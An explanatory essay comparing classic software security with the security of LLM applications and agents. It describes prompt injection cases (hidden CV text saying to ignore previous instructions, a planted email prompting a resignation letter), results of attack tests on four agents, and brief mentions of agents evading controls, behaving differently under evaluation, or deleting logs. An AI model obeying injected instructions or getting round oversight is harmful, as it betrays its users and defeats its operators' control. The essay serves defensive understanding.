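# Does Software Security Advice Carry Over to AI Applications?

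## The security practices in question and how an AI application differs from ordinary software

Software security means keeping a program's data and functions away from people who have no right to them, including deliberate attackers. Over roughly fifty years, the field has settled on fairly stable advice: check incoming data, give each part of a system as little access as it needs, check every request, use more than one safeguard, and keep testing and repairing. Companies now build products on large language models (LLMs), which continue a text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. How much of the older advice still works for these products, and where do they need something new?

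If the old practices carry over, a team building an AI product can extend the security reviews and tools it already has, but if they don't, the product can pass all the usual checks and still be easy to attack. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C reported that many colleagues with web experience misunderstand prompt injection, the main new attack on LLMs, because it resembles SQL injection, which they know well. AI products also have many flaws of familiar kinds. By the time of the 2026 study *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, by Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, released in November 2025, had accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, five of them critical.

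### What the established practices assume

Much of the advice goes back to the shared computers of the 1970s, when many people with different rights used one machine. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), started from an awkward feature of the goal: a secure system has to prevent every unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, someone would have to anticipate every possible threat. Testers who tried to break into the general-purpose systems of the time had succeeded again and again. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, the two computer scientists offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious:

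- economy of mechanism (keep the design small and simple)
- fail-safe defaults (refuse access unless a rule grants it)
- complete mediation
- open design (do not rely on attackers' ignorance of how the system works)
- separation of privilege
- least privilege
- least common mechanism (share as little machinery between users as possible)
- psychological acceptability (make protection easy to use correctly)

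They called these warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one of them may still be sound, but someone should look at it again.

Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the permissions the job requires. An error can then do less harm, and if someone misuses a permission, investigators have fewer programs to check. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on application security, applies the rule to a login page. The login page only needs to read stored usernames and passwords, while the sign-up page needs to add new ones. The two pages should therefore connect to the database under different accounts, because a shared account would also let the login page write to it. The developer can set these permissions because the login page's task is known in advance and stays the same.

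Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running. A reference monitor is the trusted component that checks each requested action against a policy before it happens. The trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that complete mediation requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. They were also skeptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

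Practitioners have followed these principles unevenly. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". An AI product that lacks complete mediation is like much ordinary software in this respect.

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not cause a breach. The closest principle on the 1975 list is separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident or deception opens it. The benefit depends on the safeguards failing independently. Suppose two filters each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss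 the same attacks, one in ten still gets through.

Input validation came later. GitHub's *Validate all the things* (2022) defines it as letting only properly formatted data into a component. For example, a date field accepts only dates, and a quantity field accepts only whole numbers within a range. MITRE, the US organisation that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, suggests that developers describe the permitted input in a formal language and build a "recognizer" for it, as a separate layer between the raw input and the rest of the program. The better forms of validation follow the principle of fail-safe defaults by listing what may enter and rejecting everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder had explained why when discussing permissions. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually shows up quickly because a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas nobody may notice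 when a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets the wrong person in.

Validation depends on the data having a form that a program can check, so it is weak when that form is loose. A surname field, for example, has to accept O'Hara, but many database commands use an apostrophe to end a piece of text. GitHub therefore describes validation as useful but only a secondary defence, and OWASP warns that validated data is not necessarily safe to paste into a command.

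Testing, patching and continuous review rest on the assumption that a flaw has a specific location, so an engineer can find it, change it and confirm that the change worked. Normal use does not reveal most security flaws, because ordinary users do not look for ways to gain improper access. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore wanted a system's protective parts to be small enough for people to inspect line by line, and open enough for many reviewers to examine without weakening the protection.

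### A login form, attacked and repaired

A single example brings most of these practices together. Take a login form with a box for a username and a box for a password. Behind it is a database that accepts commands in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A careless developer builds each command by joining pieces of text: some fixed wording, then whatever the visitor typed, then more fixed wording. The program first turns the password into a hash, a scrambled form that it can compare with the stored one. When Tom logs in, the database receives this:

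```
SELECT id FROM users
WHERE user_name = 'tom' AND password_hash = '9f2c'
```

The database returns a row only if the name and the hash both match, and the program lets the visitor in if it gets a row back.

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. But a visitor can type a quotation mark too. OWASP uses the textbook input `tom' or '1'='1`, and if someone types that into the username box with any password at all, the joined-up command reads:

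```
SELECT id FROM users
WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1' AND password_hash = '9f2c'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark closes the name early, so the database reads what follows as part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition now holds for every row whose name is tom, whatever its password, and for any row whose hash matches. The database returns Tom's row, and the visitor is logged in as Tom. In this attack, called SQL injection, the developer meant the box to hold a name, but the database treated part of what the visitor typed as logic.

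In the repaired version the developer writes a parameterised query, with placeholders where the data will go:

```
SELECT id FROM users
WHERE user_name = ? AND password_hash = ?
```

The program first sends this text to the database, which parses it as two comparisons joined by AND. The program supplies the two values only after that structure is fixed, and the database uses them only for comparison. If the stranger types the same string as before, the database looks for a user whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody.

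The data can no longer become a command because the database finishes parsing the command before the data arrives. Unlike a filter, this defence doesn't have to recognise hostile input, so it works equally well against attacks nobody has thought of yet. OWASP strongly discourages the older method of escaping, in which the program tries to neutralise special characters in the input before pasting it into the query, and says it cannot guarantee that escaping will stop every injection. Placeholders can stand for values but not for the names of tables or columns, so for those names OWASP falls back on a fixed list of permitted ones. It also recommends adding validation and least privilege to parameterised queries as defence in depth. If one query still joins text the old way, a read-only account will at least keep the attacker from altering the records.

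Processors can also keep instructions separate from data. A program's memory holds both, and in a buffer overflow an attacker sends more data than the program has set aside room for, so the excess spills into neighbouring memory. If the attacker can then get the processor to run those bytes, it executes data as instructions. Modern operating systems counter this by marking each block of memory as writable or executable but never both. An attacker may still write bytes into the wrong place, but the processor will not run them from a writable block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, cites this mechanism and the parameterised query as earlier answers to the recurring problem of mixing instructions and data.

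### How the repair spread

SQL injection had a complete fix years before everyone used it. David C dates the first descriptions of the flaw to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites but few of them had dealt with the risk. A decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults and habits, and he writes that the flaw is now rare on websites.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) is less encouraging, ranking SQL injection second, up from third the year before. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the ranking draws on 39,080 vulnerability records. SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000, but records for most other weaknesses rose too because there were more records overall. These findings may be compatible with David C's account, which was about websites. MITRE counts reported flaws in all kinds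 of software, and it counts each report once, however many sites run the software.

Still, SQL injection is not rare in software generally. In a *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described it as a persistent class of defect in commercial products. They issued the alert after an attack on a file-transfer product affected thousands of organisations. The alert notes that MySQL, a database system, introduced prepared statements (the mechanism behind parameterised queries) in 2004, about six years before the peak in the NCSC's account. It asks executives to order a formal review of their code and then remove the entire class of defect. This request makes sense only because reviewers know to look for places where a program joins outside text to a command, which developers can rewrite.

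### How an LLM application works

At its simplest, an LLM application is a program that assembles a text, sends it to a model and uses the text that comes back. The model and its input are new, but much of the application is conventional software, with user accounts, databases and network connections. A login form in an AI product needs a parameterised query as much as any other login form.

The model's input is the context window, a single stream of text. It usually begins with the developer's instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the user's request and any outside material the task requires, such as an email, a web page or search results. The developer can label each part, but the labels are also in the stream, and the model processes all of it together.

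Many products go further and give the model tools. A tool is an executable function with defined arguments: one might search the web, another might send an email or run a command on the user's computer. Pirch and colleagues adopt a short definition from the programmer Simon Willison, by which an agent is an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. They trace the loop with a small request, to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet:

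1. The message arrives, and the runtime (the conventional program around the model) checks that the sender is allowed to talk to the agent.
2. The runtime collects what the model will need, which includes the earlier conversation, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools. From these it builds the system prompt.
3. It starts a list of messages with the system prompt and the user's request, and sends the list to the model.
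4. The model produces a piece of text. If that text has the form of a tool call, say for the forecast in the user's city, the runtime parses it, runs the tool and appends the result to the list.
5. The runtime sends the longer list back to the model, which now has the forecast in front of it and may call the spreadsheet tool.
6. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the runtime reaches a fixed limit on steps. The user then gets a reply.

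The fourth step matters most for security because it turns the model's text into an action in the world and adds outside text to the context that will shape the next action. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context.

The developer of the login page wrote out every path the program can take, whereas in an agent the model chooses the next tool call based on everything in the context so far. Agents in the OpenClaw family can load "skills", written descriptions of how to do some job, and the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the surrounding text, the model and the task. Security rules that a developer writes into the system prompt don't reliably constrain the agent either, because only the model applies them and later text can override them.

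An agent's task is also less fixed than that of ordinary software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps. An app's developer builds it for a set purpose and can choose its permissions from a list before anyone installs it. An agent gets its task from the user in plain language, and the task can change during the conversation. This makes least privilege somewhat harder to apply, because it relies on someone knowing the task in advance.

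### A CV with hidden text

David C's example of the new attack is a system that helps recruiters sort applications. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the program adds each candidate's CV to the same prompt. One candidate has hidden text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model follows that text, it is treating data as an instruction.

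This is prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. The attack is direct when the user types the offending text into the application, and indirect when the model reads that text in a document, email or web page, as it does here. The candidate never uses the recruiter's system. The recruiter does, but has done nothing wrong and may see nothing odd on the page.

Set beside the login form, the case looks familiar for most of its length:

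| | Login form | CV screening |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer wants done | Find the user with this name and password | Score this CV against the requirements |
| What comes from outside | The contents of the username box | The candidate's document |
| What the attacker adds | A quotation mark and an extra condition | A hidden sentence addressed to the model |
| What goes wrong | The database parses part of a name as a command | The model acts on part of a CV as an instruction |
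| What separates the two | Placeholders, fixed before the data arrives | Nothing equivalent in current models |

The similarity ends at the last row. A database uses a grammar to finish reading the command before it starts handling values, whereas an LLM processes the developer's sentence and the candidate's sentence in the same way to predict what comes next. This is why David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. There is also no obvious format to check, because a CV is free prose and a sentence meant for the model can be as grammatical as one about the candidate's last job.

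People in the field disagree about how much this difference matters. One view is that an AI application is still software, and that the established practices cover most of what goes wrong with it if teams actually apply them. Others, such as David C, argue that LLMs remove the boundary between instructions and data on which the strongest of the old defences depended, so builders can reduce the risk and limit the damage but should not expect to eliminate the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the old design principles still apply, provided that builders treat the model as untrusted and have a reference monitor outside it check what it tries to do.

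## The view that AI applications are software and existing practice carries over

One argument for carrying existing practice over is that much of an AI application is ordinary code. User accounts, databases, file readers and network connections surround the model, and attackers learned to break into those long before LLMs. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post on CISA's website, Lai and Spring wrote that AI is a type of software system. They argued that companies that make it should therefore plan for their customers' security from the first idea to the product's retirement, and ship a product that is safe to use without extra settings or cost.

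Most of the post concerns routine work that AI teams had put off. A program that opens a model file should not run code contained in the file. Flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers, the public identifiers that let defenders track a flaw and its repair. A product's bill of materials, the list of its components, should include the model and its data.

The two CISA officials also argued that AI-specific protection matters mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can either fool the model or take over the computer that runs it, and attackers have well-practised ways of taking over computers. Securing the rest first is good advice for a team with unpatched servers, but it is less convincing for an LLM application that reads email, because an attacker who can send the application a message may not need to break into anything. The post's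 examples are doctored inputs that make cars misbehave or hide objects from security cameras. Even there, Lai and Spring accepted that the problem differs in practice from ordinary input validation.

### Six agencies on agents

In May 2026 six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US applied the same reasoning to agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the directorate wrote with CISA and four others, they describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and advise organisations to manage them within the security frameworks they already have. They sort the risks into five categories:

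| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs, or someone takes over its identity | A purchasing agent can reach finance, email and contracts, and an attacker gets that access through a minor tool |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | A support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up |
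| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid reboots |
| Structural | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents an answer and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents approve a wrong payment and their logs are in fragments |

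The first two rows describe old problems. The purchasing agent is a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The support agent relies on the result of an earlier check, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

Most of the remedies are familiar too. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and only the access its task requires, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions. A central policy service should check every request. Agents should use only approved tools and should not be able to write to the logs of their own actions. A person should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it deploys any agent, including least privilege,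 secure development and a tested plan for incidents.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why they expect these controls to work even when the model behaves badly. A company gives an agent write access across its file systems so that it can install patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. If the agent had lacked permission to modify the logs, they would have survived however the model interpreted the request.

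CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* says the guidance's central message is that agentic AI "does not require an entirely new security discipline". The agencies similarly tell organisations to handle AI security inside established frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". But this advice is about where the work belongs, and it leaves open whether the known methods are good enough. The agencies have more doubts about those methods than the summary suggests, although CyberScoop reported some of them later in the article.

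They consider agents harder to secure than traditional systems because the available tools have gaps, the standards are immature, and an agent may change its behaviour during evaluation. They think current evaluation methods are so limited that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible. They also think examining one component at a time is insufficient, so they recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method, for studying how the parts of a system interact. Above all, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They would have less reason to advise this if they thought the familiar controls were enough. The guidance offers invented scenarios rather than measurements, so it is better evidence of what experienced defenders believe than of what works.

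The UK's NCSC, one of the six, published a shorter version. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC told organisations to apply existing cyber hygiene from the start and pointed them to a European standard, EN 304 223, for best practice.

### The European standard and the American overlays

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Much of the text would suit any software product. Developers and operators must limit the system's permissions to what it needs, give outsiders a way to report flaws, follow secure supply-chain processes, keep logs, deliver patches and test their incident plans.

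The additions mostly extend these duties to things that older software does not have. Developers must record where public training data came from, because they may learn only after training that someone had poisoned it. When they release parts of a model, they must publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that let others check that the files are genuine. They should log changes to the system prompt and test a major update as though it were a new model.

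Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes the ETSI standard as treating AI as a distinct category of technology. AI security can still be considered a subset of cybersecurity, since ETSI manages the new risks within that discipline. The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the differences from traditional software, but none of its provisions mentions prompt injection. The closest provisions require developers to sanitise inputs and build systems that withstand adversarial attacks, and ETSI leaves implementation examples to a companion guide. ETSI also warns that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after operators apply the controls.

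ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025 and lists no directive or regulation as its basis. This suggests companies follow the standard by choice unless a customer or regulator asks for it.

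In the US, the standards agency NIST is reusing existing rules even more directly. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay is a selection from the catalogue adjusted for one kind of system. In an outline for discussion, NIST (2026) assumed that an organisation already has the catalogue's baseline controls for moderate-impact systems. To create an overlay for AI, it proposed matching known attacks on AI to existing controls and adjusting the controls where necessary.

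The outline lists eleven example controls, including least privilege and vulnerability scanning. NIST planned to expand the explanatory discussion for all eleven and recommend settings for one, but not to change any of the requirements. Under the new discussion of least privilege, for instance, an organisation should minimise what models and data pipelines can access. This is fairly good evidence that the wording of existing controls can cover AI. However, the eleven are only a sample, and NIST invited suggestions for controls that the catalogue lacks. Agents are also a harder case than the predictive AI that the outline deals with, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or rank job applicants.

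NIST had meant to release the first two overlay drafts by the end of June, but on 20 October 2026 the January outline was still the latest document on the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST gave the page that name the same day, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans to publish the volume on agents last and aims to finish the series in 2027. Use of the overlays will be voluntary, according to NIST's answers to common questions.

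NIST is similarly extending its advice on security incidents to AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the three agencies drew on NIST's existing incident guide for ten voluntary practices, which cover agents that get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation. But NIST also warns, in a report quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

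### Agents as operating systems

Pirch and colleagues argued that an agent resembles an operating system closely enough to use the same defences. They then tested the familiar controls on a working agent, which none of the documents discussed so far did.

An operating system lets people and programs share a computer without having to trust them. Its privileged core, the kernel, controls the hardware. A program that wants to read a file or open a network connection has to ask the kernel, using one of a fixed set of requests known as system calls. The researchers match the parts of an agent to this design:

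| Part of an agent | Counterpart in an operating system |
|---|---|
| Model | User, whom the system does not trust |
| Runtime | Kernel |
| Tools | System calls |
| Skills | Programs |
| Context window | Memory |
| Files | Disk storage |
| Gateway for messages | Network connection |
| Timed tasks | Scheduler |

A good operating system limits the damage when a user falls for a phishing email or installs malware. Pirch and colleagues want an agent's runtime to do the same when the model is manipulated. They see little prospect of making models resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future, so they assume that an attacker can make the model produce any output, and they require the runtime to stay secure even then.

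This describes how agents should work more than how they do. In many current agents, the tools, the memory, the file access and the code that runs the model all have the same privileges, so no component serves as a kernel that the others cannot override.

The researchers say that some defences transfer directly and others need adapting, while some of the agent's abilities stay insecure by design. They consider sandboxing and interface filtering ready to use. A sandbox confines a program to explicitly allowed files and connections. IronClaw, a security-focused agent, runs many of its tools in sandboxes that can access only a working folder and a list of permitted web addresses. Filtering limits whom the agent can contact. It has to cover web browsing, email, chat and shell commands, because an attacker who finds one route closed will try another.

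Other mechanisms need more work. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, so programs can share data only through defined channels. But an agent's tools share one context, so one tool's output can influence the next call. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context that holds only the data it needs, but none of the agents they studied had a deliberate policy of this kind. Permissions also need adapting. Skills could declare which ones they need, as phone apps do, so that a weather skill would have no access to email. However, users tend to tire of permission requests and approve too much.

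Mixing instructions and data remains insecure, because an LLM has no reliable internal equivalent of the memory protection that keeps a processor from running data as code.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

For the case study, the researchers divided agents like OpenClaw into four kinds and chose the project with the most GitHub stars from each. OpenClaw itself represents agents built for broad usefulness. IronClaw is built primarily for security. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code so that people can review it. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a locked-down container.

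OpenClaw's many published vulnerabilities, including five critical and 41 high-severity ones, had already raised concern. They are consistent with the view that AI products suffer from ordinary bugs, but the count does not show how many of the flaws were ordinary, and a project this popular also attracts many people looking for flaws. Researchers at VirusTotal separately found hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw.

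Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to a clean copy before every test. They wrote 16 attack scenarios to test particular protections. In some, the attacker only sent the agent messages, and in others the owner had installed a malicious skill. The attacker knew the agent's source code but had no direct access to the computer. A monitor in the machine's kernel recorded file writes, network traffic and similar events, so the researchers could see what the agent had done as well as what it claimed. They gave each attack up to three tries and counted it as successful if any of them worked.

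The numbers of successful attacks, by the protection they were meant to test, were:

| Protection (number of attacks) | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface (2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users and skills (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandbox (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network filtering (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

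OpenClaw fell to every attack. IronClaw fell to seven and resisted only five. The other four did not apply because they target features it lacks. Nanobot also fell to seven, but it resisted eight, and one did not apply.

The sandbox tests are the best evidence that old defences transfer. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed all five, whereas the other three agents failed two out of fifteen between them. Pirch and colleagues attribute those two failures to minor mistakes, which let them change IronClaw's configuration and read NemoClaw's system prompt. NemoClaw is informative because it runs OpenClaw inside a container. The container stopped five attacks that work on OpenClaw without it, and did so without requiring changes to OpenClaw or the model, but all five attacks on isolation still succeeded.

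Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user tells the agent a secret and a different user gets it by asking. In the other, an outsider gets the agent to message a third person, although these agents are supposed only to reply. Neither attack depends on a hidden instruction in a document. A web service that showed one customer's messages to another would have a plain access-control bug, which engineers know how to fix by keeping each user's data in a separate session. Much of what the study found is a lack of this kind of engineering, as one would expect from Lai and Spring's argument.

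The study has limits. The researchers mostly kept the recommended default settings, so an expert might have configured some agents more safely, though they reply that ordinary users should not need an expert. They chose attacks to match the mechanisms they wanted to test and left out longer chains that might get around a sandbox. The results therefore show that a working sandbox stops the direct attacks it is designed for, but give little evidence of how often real attackers would find another way. The agents were only a few months old, and the researchers told the developers about the weaknesses, so later versions may do better.

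The main results also come from a single model, Qwen3.5. The researchers repeated the tests with two Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5.5, without adapting the attacks to them. IronClaw's results barely changed, but the number of successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 16 with Qwen3.5 to 9 and 11 with the Gemini models and 5 with GPT-5.5. Pirch and colleagues stress that many attacks still worked and that no model stopped them all. But the drop from 16 to 5 suggests that where the software has no barriers of its own, security depends heavily on whether the model refuses. They doubt that refusals would hold against a more careful attacker, since a simple prompt injection was enough to overcome one by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

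### What the view concedes about prompt injection

People who hold this view do not claim that existing practice solves prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend input validation and filters for malicious instructions, but they say that input controls only "partially mitigate" many common risks. Pirch and colleagues say that separating instructions from data is harder for LLMs than for processors, and they do not regard any current defence against prompt injection as a robust boundary. They want builders to label untrusted data with its origin, track where it goes, and check each tool call against a policy outside the model.

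The comparison with operating systems is weakest in tracing a request to its origin. A kernel can identify which user's program made a system call. When a model issues a request to send an email, the runtime cannot determine from the request alone whether the owner wanted it or a sentence in a web page prompted it. Labels recording where each piece of text came from could help if the runtime could keep them attached while the model mixes its sources.

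Containment also does little when the attacker's goal is part of the application's normal job. In the NCSC's recruitment example, a sandbox could keep the hidden text from making the application access the company's files or send messages, but the candidate would still get the interview.

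## The view that language models break the assumptions behind existing practice

Pirch and colleagues treat the mixing of instructions and data as one weak point in a system that familiar defences can otherwise protect. David C thinks it should change how developers approach the whole product. His argument runs as follows:

1. SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting (in which an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser) all happen because a system handles data as instructions.
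2. In each case the system has different ways of processing instructions and data, so engineers can fix the flaw by enforcing the difference, as a parameterised query does.
3. An LLM has no such difference to enforce, because it only ever predicts the next token.
4. It is therefore "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that developers can eliminate SQL injection.

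Researchers are trying to detect injected instructions, train models to prioritize the developer's instructions, and mark outside text as data. David C sees these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He expects such methods to make attacks harder without stopping them.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead of a form of code injection. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the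 billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was acting on two authorities, its own and the customer's, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Hardy considered blocking the billing file by name, which would leave other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory, which would stop people who had a right to write there. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

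Hardy's answer was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a modern version in which a separate program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file instead of its name.

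Capabilities do not stop every confused deputy attack. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) proves that some still work when the attacker points the deputy at a target only indirectly. It also proves that a system can prevent confused deputy attacks by tracking provenance, which means recording where each value came from and what it influenced.

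Both remedies rely on an engineer being able to tell the deputy's parts apart. Hardy's compiler wrote statistics at one point in its code and debugging output at another, so each could use its own capability. An LLM has no such separate points, because it produces every request from its whole context. Strict provenance tracking would have to treat everything the model writes as influenced by everything it has read. This is how David C's "inherently confusable" deputy differs from Hardy's.

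### What builders should do about it

David C concludes that builders should reduce the likelihood and the impact of prompt injection, since they cannot count on removing it. They should assume that an attacker who fools a model can use any tool the model can call, as though the attacker had direct access to it. Conventional code should therefore limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces. He likes a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that reads email from strangers would then have only the tools that a stranger should be allowed to use.

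Developers can make attacks less likely to work by marking outside text as data. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. He also recommends logging tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may give an early warning.

He tells buyers to distrust anyone who claims to "stop" prompt injection. At least one vendor agrees. Mick McNeil, the chief of Deliverance AI, said, "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

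David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM. How much risk is tolerable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A recruiter can probably accept occasionally interviewing the wrong candidate, because the interview gives the company another chance to notice the mistake. A company whose agent pays invoices could lose more from a mistake, so it might keep the LLM out of the step that releases the money.

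Much of this is existing practice. David C matched his recommendations to an ETSI specification with the same title as the European standard. Five months later, the NCSC co-signed the six-agency guidance, which urges organisations to use the controls they already have. So the NCSC supports both views. David C wants organisations to use existing controls, but doubts only that any of them will fix the flaw.

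### Fixed permissions and changing tasks

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, that traditional access control can fall short for agents even when nobody is attacking. Such systems identify a user or program, give it a fixed set of permissions and allow any action those permissions cover. They take little account of why the program requests data, what it did earlier or who will receive the result. This hardly matters for a login page, whose code is fixed. But an agent might use a person's medical details properly with a health service and then pass them to a restaurant-booking service without exceeding its permissions.

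Attackers can also exploit fixed permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP. He said that in some attacks a list of approved commands had helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack needed.

Tran and colleagues are right about agents, but access control has never prevented misuse by someone entitled to the data. A hospital clerk who is allowed to read medical records can also show them to the wrong person, so hospitals rely on training and audits as well as passwords. Agents bring this weakness into software, where fixed code used to limit it.

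The researchers also keep more of existing practice than their criticism suggests. Their proposal retains least privilege and complete mediation, and adds a judgement about what is appropriate. A checkpoint outside each agent would intercept every outgoing message and request, and apply fixed rules where those are enough. Where the answer depends on context, a separate component would use the data, the task and the user's intent to decide whether to allow the request, change it, refuse it or refer it to a person.

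The proposal is a design without test results, and its designers acknowledge several gaps. An attacker could get the checkpoint to approve a bad request by manipulating the context the agent supplies. Fixed rules also work best when an organisation knows its agents and their workflows in advance, but agents often create sub-agents and start using new tools as they run.

### The laboratories' case for training

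People who accept that LLMs have no built-in boundary still disagree about how far the risk can fall. David C expects some risk to remain, which organisations will have to manage through design and operation. The AI laboratories agree that the problem is unsolved, but they think new methods can make successful attacks rare enough for people to trust agents with valuable work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set itself the goal in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025) of building agents that can handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk". It considered a 1% success rate for attackers too high to ignore.

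The main method is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to resist the attacks that worked. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company does this for an agent that operates a web browser. Another LLM acts as the attacker. It writes a hidden instruction and tries it in a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act after reading it. The attacker then revises the instruction and tries again. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for successful attempts, so its attacks improve over many rounds. OpenAI then trains the browser agent against the attacks it has found. In one attack, a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

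OpenAI argues that this gives the defender an advantage, because its own attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, and will improve as the underlying models do. The company hopes to find new kinds of attack before criminals do. Its post explains the method but gives no success rates from before or after the training, so it does not show how much the training helped.

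The best figures come from Anthropic's 2026 announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Anthropic collects attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and real use, and trains new models on them. Its latest models resisted every attack in its original test, so it replaced the test with a harder one that uses attacks from professional testers. Among the attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 3.8% against Opus 5, from July 2026. With classifiers that screen web content and check each action, none succeeded against Opus 5, though Anthropic still calls prompt injection a moving target.

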